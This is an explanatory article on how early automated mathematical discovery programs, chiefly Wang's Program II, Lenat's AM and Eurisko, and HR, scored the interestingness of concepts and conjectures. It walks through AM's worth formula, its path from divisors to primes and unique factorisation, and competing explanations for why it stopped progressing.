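# How automated mathematical discovery programs scored interestingness, from AM to HR

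## Why does a discovery program need a measure of interestingness?

Automated mathematical discovery is the attempt to write computer programs that invent mathematical definitions and propose statements about them. In the related field of automated theorem proving, a person supplies a statement and the computer looks for a proof. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, a small number of discovery programs explored number theory, graph theory and algebra with no set problem to solve. Each used an interestingness measure, a rule for telling promising ideas from dull ones, which could be a number or a pass-or-fail test. The term does not imply that mathematicians judge ideas in a similar way. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) surveys five of these programs and deliberately leaves that question open.

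A theorem prover may use rules of thumb too, but anyone can tell when it has succeeded. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang described a prover he had written for an IBM 704 computer in the summer of 1958. Given a statement of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), the program printed either a proof or a disproof. It proved about 220 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in about 37 minutes, all but three minutes of which went to reading and printing. Checking has since become routine. Five programs in five programming languages verify the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal proofs, and the public leaderboard of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, ranks AI systems by how many problems they have solved.

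Good definitions can't be counted the way solved problems can. A program that invents the concept of a prime number has not solved a problem, and no checker can determine that this concept is better than the concept of a number with exactly seventeen divisors.

### Concepts, conjectures and heuristics

A concept is a mathematical definition that a program can test or compute. "Divisor" is one such concept. The number 3 is a divisor of 12 because it divides 12 without remainder. Counting the divisors of a number n gives another concept, written τ(n). For n from 1 to 10, its values are 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4. The numbers in this range with exactly two divisors are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are examples of the concept "prime number". A discovery program often works with stored examples because it can compute with them directly.

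A conjecture is a statement about concepts that fits the program's examples but has not been proved. A program whose only examples of primes were 3, 5 and 7 could conjecture that every prime is odd, and adding 2 would refute it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has gone more than two and a half centuries without a proof or a counterexample. In pure mathematics, one exception refutes a statement. Colton and colleagues point out that a result that held for 90% of the data would be noteworthy in the physical sciences but probably uninteresting in pure mathematics. Every surviving conjecture fits all of the program's data, so the program needs another way to rank them.

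A discovery program's guidance comes from heuristics, rules of thumb that propose, carry out or evaluate a step and may be wrong. (Wang preferred the word "strategy" because he thought "heuristic" often meant no more than a method without guarantees.) "Discard a concept if a long search turns up no examples" is a reasonable heuristic that would rid a program of many worthless concepts, but it would also discard the odd perfect numbers. A perfect number is one whose divisors add up to twice the number itself. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Mathematicians have studied odd perfect numbers for a very long time and still do, although they have never found one.

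### How fast the candidates multiply

Without unlimited time, a program can't build every possible concept and let its users choose, because the number of concepts grows too quickly. HR, a program of the late 1990s, made new concepts by applying general operations to those it already had. Colton and colleagues report that it could often turn a single concept into around 20 new ones and could combine any pair of concepts into a third. Suppose a program starts with one concept, "divisor", each concept yields exactly 20 others, each pair yields exactly one, and in each round the program performs every operation it has not yet performed.

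| Round | New, from one concept | New, from a pair | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| 2 | 400 | 210 | 631 |
| 3 | 12,200 | 198,555 | 211,386 |

A fourth round would take the total past 22 billion. Most of the growth comes from the pairs, because their number increases with the square of the number of existing concepts. By the end of round three, they account for about 94% of all the concepts built. The total grows even faster when a program starts with more concepts. With 115, the number that the earliest of the main programs started with, the same rates give nearly 9,000 concepts after one round and about 40 million after two.

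Many of these candidates would be duplicates. "Integers with exactly two divisors" and "integers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves" both define the primes, and a program can easily reach both. Removing duplicates saves little work, because the program has to build the second definition, and sometimes prove something about it, before it can detect the match. Looking for conjectures would add more work, since checking whether each pair of concepts in the last row might be equivalent would take another 22 billion comparisons.

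The difficulty of finding worthwhile ideas is older than computers. In *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making*, Larson traces it to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who credited Henri Poincaré with the view that invention works by combining ideas and that there are a great many possible combinations, nearly all of them worthless.

The usual response is best-first search. The program keeps a list of things it could do next, each with a score. It works on the entry with the highest score, adds any new possibilities to the list with their own scores, and repeats. AM's agenda, a list of tasks in order of worth, worked this way. If τ(n) scores well, the program explores it next. It might look at the numbers for which τ(n) is odd, which up to 10 are the squares 1, 4 and 9, or at the numbers that τ(n) divides, which are 1, 2, 8 and 9. With time to build 631 concepts,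 a program can either complete two rounds of the table or follow a few lines of thought to a depth that exhaustive search cannot reach in practice. The score determines which lines a best-first program follows, so the program misses concepts that its measure underrates, at any depth.

### Wang's Program II

The first attempt to have a machine choose its own theorems used filters rather than a score. After showing that a computer could prove theorems, Wang wrote a second program to find out whether a computer could also select the theorems to prove. He planned to build in some "principles of triviality", print whatever passed them, and use the output to find further principles. He hoped the machine would eventually arrive at either the theorems that logicians already found interesting or many interesting new ones.

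Program II first generated every formula of exactly six symbols that used no letters other than P, Q and R. There are 651, of which 362 are copies of the other 289 with the letters renamed. It then took the formulae two at a time and formed up to four statements from each pair: that the first implies the second, that the second implies the first, that at least one is true, and that they are not both true. Its crude filters removed pairs that only repeated other pairs with the letters changed, combinations that were trivial because one member was already a theorem, and implications from a formula to itself. The program tested all the remaining statements and stored the true ones.

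Wang's program formed and tested about 14,000 statements an hour and kept about 1,000 of them as theorems. A complete run would have covered about half a million statements in 40 hours and left some 36,000 theorems to read. Wang ran it for a few hours and found the pile so large that he did not try to analyse it. One of the theorems he published is obviously true and of no interest. In Larson's translation into modern notation, it amounts to the claim that if P, Q and R are all true, then "P implies R" is true exactly when P is.

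Wang explained that so many statements were theorems because of how Program II built them. A statement in three letters is a theorem only if it is true under all eight ways of making the letters true or false, which an arbitrary pattern of truth values achieves once in 256 times. But each statement that Program II formed was in effect an "or" between two parts, which is true in three cases out of four. The chance of being true in all eight cases was therefore three quarters to the eighth power, or about a tenth, which the filters then cut to a fourteenth. Because the program's method made theorems so common, truth was nearly useless as a sign of merit.

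The experiment had little chance of success in propositional logic, where Larson finds it hard to imagine any new statement being interesting, however good the filter. But programs outside logic also produced too many statements. The first version of Graffiti, a graph theory program that appeared a quarter of a century later, produced thousands. Davila (2024), in *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti*, describes filtering such large numbers of statements as a key challenge for the early systems.

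### Judging an idea before its consequences

Wang closed his paper by considering possible better criteria, and later programs tried measures related to several of them. A machine that had produced many proofs could count how often a theorem or an expression recurred, and call the frequent ones important. He thought this unreliable, since the proofs printed by any given time might share some accidental feature. He preferred a test based on length, in which a short formula that has only long proofs is a "deep" theorem, and a short expression that is equivalent only to very long ones is a "rich" concept. One could also take existing mathematics as a guide and pick out mechanically what is central to it, but that means looking backwards. He could not supply a "forward-looking mechanizable criterion for mathematical centrality".

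His test of depth has the same problem. To know that a theorem has only long proofs, one must have a proof and reason to think that no short one exists. Larson makes the related complaint that these criteria are for ranking theorems and don't help decide which unproved statements are worth the effort of a proof, a decision that a program needs help with during its search.

Colton and colleagues regard timing as a basic difference between automated discovery and ordinary mathematics. A program often has to assess an idea immediately after introducing it, whereas mathematicians may take a very long time to find out how valuable an idea is. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, the statement that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. They suggest that if it had been easy to prove, it could have ended up in the appendix of a number theory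 textbook. Its importance came from the centuries of attempts to prove it, and a measure based only on the theorem's wording could not have predicted those attempts.

The primes are a small example of this. When a program sorts the numbers from 1 to 10 by how many divisors they have, "exactly two" gives 2, 3, 5 and 7, and "exactly four" gives 6, 8 and 10. The two definitions are equally short, and the first has only one more example. The primes stand out because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but a program can discover that only after building further concepts from the primes. A program that uses best-first search will build those concepts only if it first gives the primes a high score.

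A partial remedy is to revise the scores. Colton and colleagues distinguish immediate measures, which a program computes once and never changes, from evolving ones, which it updates as new examples, concepts and conjectures arrive. With evolving measures, a concept that appears in several new conjectures can move up the list, but a concept near the bottom has few chances to appear in them.

Two programs can compute the same measure correctly and still give a concept opposite ratings. Suppose the measure is the number of examples and the concept is even primes, of which 2 is the only one. One program might rate the concept as dull because it has a single example, while another might rate it as interesting because that example yields the conjecture that there are no others.

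Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by giving the program a goal. Colton and colleagues advise them to give concepts and conjectures a specific task where they can, and to measure how close each comes to performing it. This works, but whoever chooses the task has to judge in advance what is interesting, and a program that explores without a set task still needs a measure of interestingness.

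### Pruning, directing and defining

Colton and colleagues distinguish three ways a program can use a measure of interestingness. It can prune its output, so that it builds a concept or conjecture but does not show it to the user. It can direct its search by building first on whatever scores highest. Or it can use the measure to define the search space, so that it never constructs the unwanted items.

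HR used its measure of complexity, which favours concepts built from few earlier concepts, in all these ways over the years. At first the measure only hid complicated results from the reader. Later versions used it to choose which concepts to develop, and still later ones used it to limit how many steps a construction could take. Each change saved more computation but made mistakes more harmful. If the measure is wrong about a concept, pruning removes only that concept from the printout, and the program keeps everything it built on it. Directing delays the concept and its descendants, perhaps for ever. A limit on the search space excludes them all, and the output doesn't show that they are missing.

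Only some measures of interestingness can be used to limit what a program generates. A program can limit complexity this way because it can count the steps in a construction before carrying them out. Surprise is much harder to use. HR estimated how surprising an equivalence was by comparing how the concepts on its two sides had been constructed, and there is no obvious way to generate only the conjectures that will pass such a test.

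Four programs took up the problem after Wang:

- **AM (1976).** Lenat (1976), in *AM*, his doctoral thesis at Stanford, describes a program that developed new concepts in elementary mathematics under the guidance of a large body of heuristics.
- **Eurisko (conceived 1976, main results published 1983).** Lenat's successor to AM could also modify the heuristics themselves.
- **Graffiti (mid-1980s).** Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote it to conjecture inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The date is Larson's; Colton and colleagues give 1988.
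- **HR (1997).** Simon Colton and colleagues at Edinburgh developed it for the algebra of finite groups and then extended it to number theory and graph theory.

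## How did AM decide what was interesting?

AM began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, equality, union and the deletion of an element. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Lenat supplied the program's heuristics. He counts 242 in one chapter of his thesis and gives a round 250 in the opening chapter, *Overview* (1976), while other accounts give 243. AM had no final goal, so a run ended when it used up its memory or a couple of hours of processor time. By then it had about 300 concepts.

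### Tasks and the agenda

AM kept a record of each concept with about 25 facets, including its definitions, examples, generalisations and specialisations, conjectures about it, and its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Most facets were blank at the start. AM only filled in blank facets and checked existing entries, and this work produced new concepts and conjectures. Each task consisted of an action, a facet and a concept, as in "fill in examples of primes".

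In the middle of a run, AM had a couple of hundred concepts with perhaps 20 blank facets each, so there were about 4,000 blanks it could try to fill. A task reached the agenda only if a heuristic had supplied a reason for it, so Lenat speaks of hundreds or thousands of tasks on the agenda, while Colton and colleagues give 4,000 as the largest number. Each task took ten or twenty seconds, so most would never run. Lenat estimated that an observer would typically consider about six of the thousands of possible tasks sensible.

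AM carried out the task at the top of the agenda by running the heuristics that applied to it. Each heuristic was an if-then rule that could add an entry to a facet, create a new concept or put further tasks on the agenda. Lenat attached each rule to the most general concept it applied to, so a rule about operations covered both set union and multiplication. AM tried the most specific rules first.

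A rule that proposed a task had to attach a reason and a rating for that reason. In one of Lenat's examples, AM tests 244 random pairs of lists for equality and finds only two equal pairs. When successes are this rare, one rule proposes generalising the concept and rates the reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which here is 3 × 242/2, or 363. Lenat wrote all these rating formulas by hand, and AM could not write new ones.

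Much of what AM found depended on generalising concepts that had few examples. Few of the pairs of sets it tried were equal, so it generalised equality to "has the same length as" and based its natural numbers on that relation.

### The worth of a task

One formula turned the ratings into the worth of the whole task. For a task J with action A, facet F and concept C, and with reasons rated R₁, R₂ and so on, Lenat gives:

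> Worth(J) = ‖√(ΣRᵢ²)‖ × [0.2 × Worth(A) + 0.3 × Worth(F) + 0.5 × Worth(C)]

The double bars mean that AM divides the square root by 1,000 and caps the result at 1. AM then multiplies this number, which it calculated from the reasons, by a weighted average of three worths, in which the concept's worth has a weight of one half.

Lenat works through the example task "check examples of primes". The action "check" has a worth of 100, the facet "examples" 700 and the concept "primes" 800. The task has four reasons behind it, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500.

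- The squares of the ratings add up to 420,000. The square root is about 648, which becomes 0.648.
- The weighted average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 700 + 0.5 × 800, or 630.
- The worth of the task is 0.648 × 630, or about 408.

Because the formula squares each reason's rating, one strong reason outweighs several weak ones, but extra reasons still help. A fifth reason rated 300 would raise this task's worth to about 450, but no number of reasons could raise it above 630 unless the worth of primes also rose. AM also used a task's worth to limit its time and memory. It allowed roughly a tenth of the worth in seconds and half of it in units of memory, so this task would get about 41 seconds and 204 units.

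Lenat fixed the worths of actions and facets by hand, and only the concept's worth changed during a run. He warned that "examples" had to rank above "specialisations", because otherwise AM might keep narrowing a concept long after nothing could satisfy it.

AM stored each reason as an English sentence and could compare two reasons only by checking whether the sentences were identical. If a heuristic proposed the same task again for the same reason, the task gained little or no priority, but the same idea in different words counted as a new reason. Tasks similar to the one AM had just finished received a bonus reason called "focus of attention", which kept the program from jumping between topics.

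Lenat called the formula an ad hoc first guess and kept it because it worked. He thought only three of its properties were essential: better reasons raise a task's worth, repeated reasons don't, and a more valuable concept makes a task more valuable. Some of his illustrations don't fit the formula. One sample agenda entry has reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 and a worth of 300, but the formula can't give more than 245 for those reasons.

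Lenat's experiments suggest that imprecise ratings did little harm. When he replaced the five quantities that first represented a concept's worth, among them its aesthetic value, usefulness and age, with a single number, AM behaved much as before. When he gave every concept the same worth at the start, AM performed noticeably worse but did not collapse. In another experiment, AM alternated between the top task on its agenda and a random one, which slowed it down by a factor of two. That is about the slowdown one would expect if the random tasks achieved almost nothing, so the order of the agenda clearly mattered even if the exact numbers did not. Lenat concluded that AM's apparent intelligence lay in the reasons and their ratings, that is, in the rules he had written.

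### Rules for judging a concept

Lenat separated the worth of a concept from the features that make one of its examples better than another. Composition, which feeds one operation's output into another, may be a valuable concept, but knowing that doesn't help to choose between particular compositions. So a concept could also have an "interest" facet, a list of features that would make its examples interesting. Lenat considered one composition, counting the divisors of a number, very interesting.

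Colton and colleagues number AM's rules and paraphrase several of them. Rules 9 to 20 apply to any concept, and rules 179 to 189 apply to compositions.

Under one of the general rules, a concept is interesting if all its examples satisfy a predicate (a yes-or-no test) that is rarely satisfied. Few numbers are squares, so a kind of number whose examples are all squares is interesting. Lenat describes a similar rule for structures such as sets and lists, which are interesting if every pair of their members satisfies the same rare predicate. Equality is a rare predicate, and a set with only one member can't fail the test, so AM had to count every one-member set as interesting.

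AM also raised a concept's worth if it had derived the concept in more than one way. It first built multiplication from operations on collections, then arrived at it three more times: as repeated addition, as the numerical counterpart of pairing every member of one set with every member of another, and from the sizes of power sets (the set of all subsets of a given set). AM gave multiplication a high worth as a result. The rule makes sense because a concept reached by several routes is less likely to be a by-product of any one of them. However, the routes were not fully independent, because AM used the same heuristics and starting concepts for all of them.

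If several attempts produced few examples of a concept, AM rated it as dull. Another rule proposed generalising a concept when its examples were scarce. Together, the two rules shifted effort from the scarce concept to a broader one. For example, equality of sets had few examples, while the broader relation "has the same length as" had plenty.

Under one rule, a composition of two operations is more interesting if it has an interesting property that neither operation has alone. For example, reversing a list usually changes it, but reversing it twice never does. Lenat also lists as a feature that a composition's results belong to the same set as its inputs. Squaring a number and then doubling the result, for instance, gives a number.

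AM also rated a concept more highly if there were interesting conjectures about it, and could abandon a concept if there were none. For example, it defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties of it and dropped it. AM had far fewer rules for judging the conjectures themselves. Colton and colleagues find only four, one of which favours conjectures that no object of a certain kind exists.

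AM could also build an interesting feature into a definition. If it had found more than 30 examples of a concept in under three seconds, a heuristic created a narrower concept that required one of the features on the list, so the new concept's examples were interesting by definition. Lenat added a table of incompatible features so that AM would not combine them.

### How interest spread from one concept to another

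Colton and colleagues found that 33 of AM's 43 heuristics for assessing concepts pass on interest derived elsewhere. Under one of them, a concept is interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept. Similarly, a conjecture was interesting if it was about a very interesting concept. The value of leading back to the starting set also depended partly on the worth of that set.

New concepts inherited worth as soon as AM created them. Multiplication had a worth of 600 when a heuristic derived squaring from it by making the two inputs equal, so squaring also started at 600, before AM had computed any squares. In such cases, a high worth reflected only the worth of the concepts from which the new one was derived.

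Because so many rules passed interest on and only ten did anything else, the source of that interest mattered a great deal. One source was the user, who could interrupt AM as it printed what it was doing and name a concept. According to Colton and colleagues, this marked the concept as interesting, and many of AM's heuristics then spread the interest to conjectures about the concept and to its close relatives. Since the concept supplied half of the weighted average in the formula, tasks about all of them moved up the agenda. Those tasks produced further concepts, which could also inherit worth. Colton and colleagues conclude that the theory would develop around whatever concept the user had named.

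Lenat also let users pick a different task from the top few on the agenda. He later wrote that users could "kick AM in one direction or another". Critics disputed how much the program had done by itself.

### From divisors to prime numbers

The best-known part of Lenat's thesis is a trace of AM's work from task 65 to task 107, with the wording tidied and many unrelated tasks removed. AM had defined natural numbers in task 44 and multiplication in task 57, and had just defined the divisors of a number.

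In task 65, AM looked for examples of "divisors of" for three reasons: it had no examples yet, the concept was new and so was the focus of attention, and the related concept of multiplication was by then very interesting. The worth of multiplication thus helped bring a concept derived from it to the top of the agenda. AM found 26 examples in 9.2 seconds, including the divisors of 6 (1, 2, 3 and 6).

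Task 66 came from a heuristic for operations that give some unusually extreme results. It creates a new concept for the inputs that lead to those results. Among sets, the extreme cases were those with no members, one, two or three, so AM looked for numbers with that many divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. It made one concept for the numbers with two divisors and another for those with three. AM also applied the same heuristic to the intersection of sets, where the extreme result is the empty set, and produced the concept of disjoint sets, which have no members in common.

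AM gave primes, the numbers with two divisors, a worth of only 100, and gave numbers with three divisors 200. It then took 49, which has three divisors, and found that two of its other concepts also included it: odd numbers and perfect squares. When AM tested both concepts on its other ten examples of numbers with three divisors, all ten were perfect squares, but not all were odd.

This led to task 67, in which AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Each root had exactly two divisors. Conversely, the square of every number with two divisors had three divisors. AM put the probability of a coincidence below 0.001 and raised the worth of all three concepts involved.

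| Concept | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| Divisors of a number | 300 | 400 |
| Numbers with two divisors (2, 3, 5, 7, …) | 100 | 600 |
| Numbers with three divisors (4, 9, 25, 49, …) | 200 | 700 |

At this point the user named the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

The formula shows how much the increase could affect a task's worth. With the same four reasons as in Lenat's worked example, the task of checking examples of primes would have a worth of 181 if primes had a worth of 100, and 343 if they had a worth of 600. AM raised the worth of primes because of a fact that has little to do with their importance. A number has exactly three divisors when it is the square of a prime p, because the divisors of such a square are 1, p and p². Because of this fact, AM ranked the squares of primes above the primes. A sample record for primes elsewhere in the thesis gives them a worth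 of 800.

The higher worth of "divisors of" also supplied one of the two reasons for task 79, in which AM examined the inverse of multiplication. This operation gives all the ways to write a number as a product of numbers greater than 1. For 12, these are 12 by itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM formed 13 conjectures from this one case and tested them on its 26 examples. The two that survived were that the list always includes the number by itself and that it always includes a product made up only of primes. AM made a new concept of these prime factorisations.

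In task 80, AM looked at 48, whose only prime factorisation is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, and formed four conjectures. It kept only the conjecture that a number has exactly one prime factorisation. This failed for 0 and 1, so AM restricted it to numbers greater than 1. The restricted conjecture is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, or unique factorisation, though AM had no means of proving it.

When AM created the primes, a heuristic attached a note to them that conjectures linking them to multiplication or division would be natural, interesting and probably useful. Unique factorisation matched this note, so AM printed a comment that the conjecture might be very useful. The comment did not come from any study of the conjecture's consequences.

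Because the inverse of multiplication had become interesting, AM then turned to the inverse of addition, which gives all the ways to write a number as a sum. In task 84, AM looked at the sums for 6 and formed 17 conjectures, including one that every number is the sum of two primes. Since 11 is not such a sum, AM changed "always" to "usually" and created a concept for the pairs of primes that add up to a given number.

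AM came to Goldbach's conjecture at task 106, when its own scores rated everything on the agenda as mediocre. The top task normally had to reach a threshold. When none did, AM collected new suggestions from all its concepts and lowered the threshold. This time it printed a warning that no task had a worth above 200. The only reason for the task it ran was that many numbers are sums of two primes and might deserve a concept of their own. AM collected 18 examples and compared them with its other concepts. Every even number except 0 and 2 was among them, which is what Goldbach's conjecture predicts.

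AM predicted that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". When the user asked why, AM printed an explanation based on the same note. AM had derived the primes from divisors, which are closely connected to multiplication and have no connection to addition.

Next, AM looked at numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. It found 11 of them, found no pattern and marked the concept to be forgotten. Lenat repeated the session and told AM to keep studying the concept. AM then defined the odd numbers of this kind and found that they are the numbers two greater than an odd prime. Lenat described such situations as unstable equilibria, in which AM might spend a great deal of time on a concept or drop it almost at once.

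### What else AM found

Lenat counted a concept as discovered if AM had defined it and rated it worth investigating, so the list of discoveries depends partly on AM's own scores. The list includes most of the obvious laws about sets, among them De Morgan's laws, which relate unions to intersections, although AM often stated them obscurely. In arithmetic, AM arrived at addition, doubling and halving, odd and even numbers, squares, fourth powers and whole-number square roots. It also found that adding a number to itself gives the same result as multiplying it by two. This was a real finding for AM because it had built addition and multiplication in different ways.

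AM reached some familiar ideas by unusual routes. It arrived at twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, by restricting addition to primes, so that two primes had to add up to a third. All primes except 2 are odd, and two odd primes have an even sum, which can't be prime, so one of the two must be 2. The other prime and the sum then differ by two, like 11 and 13.

The extreme-case heuristic also led AM in the other direction, to numbers with as many divisors as possible. A highly composite number has more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat had not expected this direction to be fruitful, and he called these numbers the major discovery that AM had motivated. He devoted an appendix to them, which he described as essentially a mathematics article.

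Lenat did not claim that AM had by itself found any mathematics new to the world, although some of its notions were new to him. AM isolated the numbers that have no whole-number square root but never came close to discovering fractions or irrational numbers. It also failed to master remainders and greatest common divisors, which limited its number theory.

In one experiment, Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there as in its original field. It generalised the equality of lines, angles and triangles and arrived at concepts such as parallel lines and similar triangles. It also found a geometric version of Goldbach's conjecture: any angle up to 180 degrees is within a degree of the sum of two angles, each measuring 0 degrees, 1 degree or a prime number of degrees up to 179.

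## Why did AM stop finding interesting things?

AM stopped making progress after a few steps. Lenat measured its progress in levels, each a valuable group of connected concepts that build on the level below. Starting from sets, AM rose one level to numbers and arithmetic, then another to primes, divisibility and unique factorisation. In plane geometry it rose only one level. Lenat writes in *Evaluating AM* (1978), his revision of the chapter that assesses the program, that these steps were nearly all of its major advances.

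Lenat sorted the two hundred or so concepts that AM had defined. About 130, including some two dozen significant ones, were acceptable, meaning that one could defend AM's reasons for exploring them or that a mathematician might have considered them. He called the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers". One was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer into a third. Given the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, it returns {False, 5, 6}. Others arose when AM looked for examples of composition, because it could compose composition with itself, then do the same to the result. This produced an almost useless operation that takes five operations and returns their composition.

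AM slowly lowered every concept's worth, but raised a concept's worth when something interesting happened to it. AM erased a concept if its worth fell too low and memory was full. It did this only near the end of a run, when it "would usually collapse from several causes including lack of space", according to a passage that Lenat kept in the file of the 1978 chapter but left out of the printed version. The printed version puts less weight on time and space and more on AM's lack of rules for making new rules.

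AM may have stopped finding interesting things because its scoring ranked good ideas too low, or because its generator, the part of the program that produces ideas, ran out of good ones. The published reports may also have overstated what AM had done.

### Was the score at fault?

Lenat's figures suggest that the score worked reasonably well. By the end, all but two of the losers had far lower worths than the acceptable concepts. AM had carried out an average of 1.5 tasks on each loser, about half as many as on each acceptable concept. By those averages, only about a fifth of the work on new concepts went to losers.

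This evidence is weaker than it looks because AM raised a concept's worth when work on it went well, so concepts with more tasks had more chances to gain worth. Lenat also wrote the scoring rules and judged the results himself.

A better test is to change the score and see whether better ideas follow. A user could interrupt AM and tell it that sets were more interesting than numbers. AM then returned to sets, but it found only elementary facts about finite ones, such as De Morgan's laws. It never reached infinite sets or diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The higher score made AM work on sets but did not lead it to deeper ideas about them, which suggests that the generator was the limitation.

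The score did have faults, and Lenat describes several in other passages that he excluded from print. Combining "empty set" with any other concept kept producing the empty set. AM gave these tasks very high priority and continued with them, when it should have stated the general pattern and moved on. A heuristic could not give a reason against a task, because the formula did not allow negative ratings. Reasons also kept their ratings after going out of date. For example, AM might propose a task because a concept had few examples, and that reason would count just as much after other tasks had found plenty.

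Lenat added a rule against repetitive behaviour, which stopped most of the loops, and he thought the exact order of the top few tasks rarely mattered. These faults wasted time, but they don't explain why AM never reached whole areas of mathematics.

### Missing heuristics

Lenat's first explanation was that AM could not invent heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up. He had attached specific heuristics to AM's starting concepts, but the concepts AM created had few, and the further it moved from its starting point, the fewer there were. AM then had to rely on very general heuristics. When it worked on numbers, for example, it used heuristics that applied to any object.

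AM could not write its own rules because Lenat had placed no restrictions on their "if" parts. This was convenient for him, but it made the rules hard for a program to inspect, analyse or combine. He had assumed that only their author would ever need to work on them.

According to this explanation, AM stopped finding interesting things mainly because of its generator. The scoring also contributed, because some heuristics evaluate concepts, and a program without heuristics specific to number theory can evaluate number theory concepts only by general criteria.

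Lenat suspected that mathematics as a whole also depends on new heuristics. His example was non-Euclidean geometry, which János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky discovered after deciding that a system could contradict intuition and still be consistent and interesting. That step was bold in the nineteenth century, but mathematicians now take it routinely.

Lenat had no easy way to test the explanation on AM. He could record what each heuristic contributed, but many were interwoven in large pieces of code and could not be traced separately. He could remove a few heuristics and run the program again, but each trial would take an hour or two of processor time, and the number of possible selections was enormous. Removing all the heuristics would have shown nothing, because AM could make only the moves they proposed. Most search programs without heuristics would wander through every legal move, but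 AM would have done nothing.

Eurisko provided a partial test. Lenat planned to make heuristics one more field in which AM could define and explore concepts. *EURISKO* (1983) reports that this proved much harder than he had expected. When he applied AM's methods for making new concepts to useful heuristics, the resulting rules were almost always useless and often worse than useless. AM may still have needed new heuristics, but its own methods could not have supplied them.

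### Short definitions in Lisp

The failure led Lenat to ask why the same methods had worked so well in mathematics. AM was written in Lisp, a programming language in which one program can easily take apart and edit another. It stored the definition of a concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of that concept. Lenat now described AM as an automatic programming system whose basic actions were changes to pieces of Lisp code. Because of what he called a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics, changing the code for one useful concept often produced the code for another useful concept.

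A simplified definition of equality for lists shows how this can happen. Two lists match if both are empty, or if neither is empty and

- (a) their first elements are the same, and
- (b) the lists match when the first element of each is removed.

To compare two lists, the program checks the first elements, removes them and applies the same definition to the rest. Under this definition, (2, 3, 5) matches only (2, 3, 5).

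Deleting line (a) stops the program from comparing elements. It still removes them one at a time from each list, so two lists match if they run out together. The edited definition means "has the same length as", and (2, 3, 5) matches (7, 7, 7). This is the relation that took AM from sets to numbers. Deleting line (b) instead makes the program compare only the first elements. The definition then means "begins with the same element as", so (2, 3, 5) matches (2, 9), and two empty lists also match. Neither edit requires any knowledge of mathematics, but each produces a relation that a person might want to name.

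Deleting a line from a definition should produce an interesting concept less often as definitions grow. For example, some numbers are the sum of two primes in only one way. Written out in full, down to operations on lists, the definition of these numbers contains addition, division and a test for primes. It has many more lines to delete than a short definition, and deleting one deep inside the test for division is unlikely to leave a property worth naming. A heuristic written as a large block of Lisp code has the same problem from the start, which is why Eurisko needed a new language for its heuristics.

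Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded more broadly that representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas, has a crucial role in forming theories. They also asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries resides. Their explanation places the fault in the generator, because scoring can't make a search productive when nearly every new candidate is worthless.

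Three years later, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in a message to an online discussion group that no one had rigorously tested any of the explanations (Dietterich, 1987, *Lenat's AM program*). He also disputed the one based on Lisp, because he thought that AM very rarely edited its definitions. *Evaluating AM* gives this some support. It lists ten main ways AM made new concepts, and several of them, such as composing two operations, swapping the inputs of one or applying it repeatedly, leave the existing definitions unchanged. But Lenat's paper on Eurisko counts composition among the changes to Lisp code, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as an edit.

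Dietterich hypothesized that AM's ways of making concepts led into a space dense with interesting mathematics. In that case, neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much, and a program that tried everything would need only moderately more time than AM. As evidence, he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of operations by brute force. It found addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, repeated exponentiation and logarithms, without altering the internal definitions of its starting concepts.

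Shen's result suggests that AM needed little guidance to reach arithmetic, the first of its two levels. The evidence that it needed little guidance to reach the second is weaker, because Dietterich's list of Shen's rediscoveries includes no primes or conjectures. Even if interesting concepts are dense near the starting point, they may be sparser further out.

### A step that worked only once

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko and found a more specific fault. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) describes discovery as a cycle in which a program uses the concepts it has just made to make more. A fixed set of operations can produce only a limited number of new definitions from a given stock of concepts, so the program must be able to apply its operations to their own results. If one operation produces concepts that the program can't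 work on, progress stops there.

Haase found such an operation, which AM called "Canonize", at the point where AM moved from sets to numbers. Canonize starts with two relations, one more general than the other, in this case "has the same length as" and "equals". It then looks for a way to rewrite lists so that two lists have the same length exactly when their rewritten versions are equal. Replacing every element with the same symbol, T, achieves this. The lists (a, b, c) and (7, 2, 9) both become (T, T, T). Lists of Ts can serve as numbers because they differ only in length. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives a list of five Ts, so joining lists works as addition.

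AM used Canonize only this once, and Haase argues that it could not have worked again. Canonize recognised only a few ways to sort collections into groups, all based on simple changes such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering elements. After the step to numbers, AM was dealing with rows of identical symbols, which have almost no structure for such changes to reveal. Canonize could not, for instance, sort numbers by their remainder when divided by 3.

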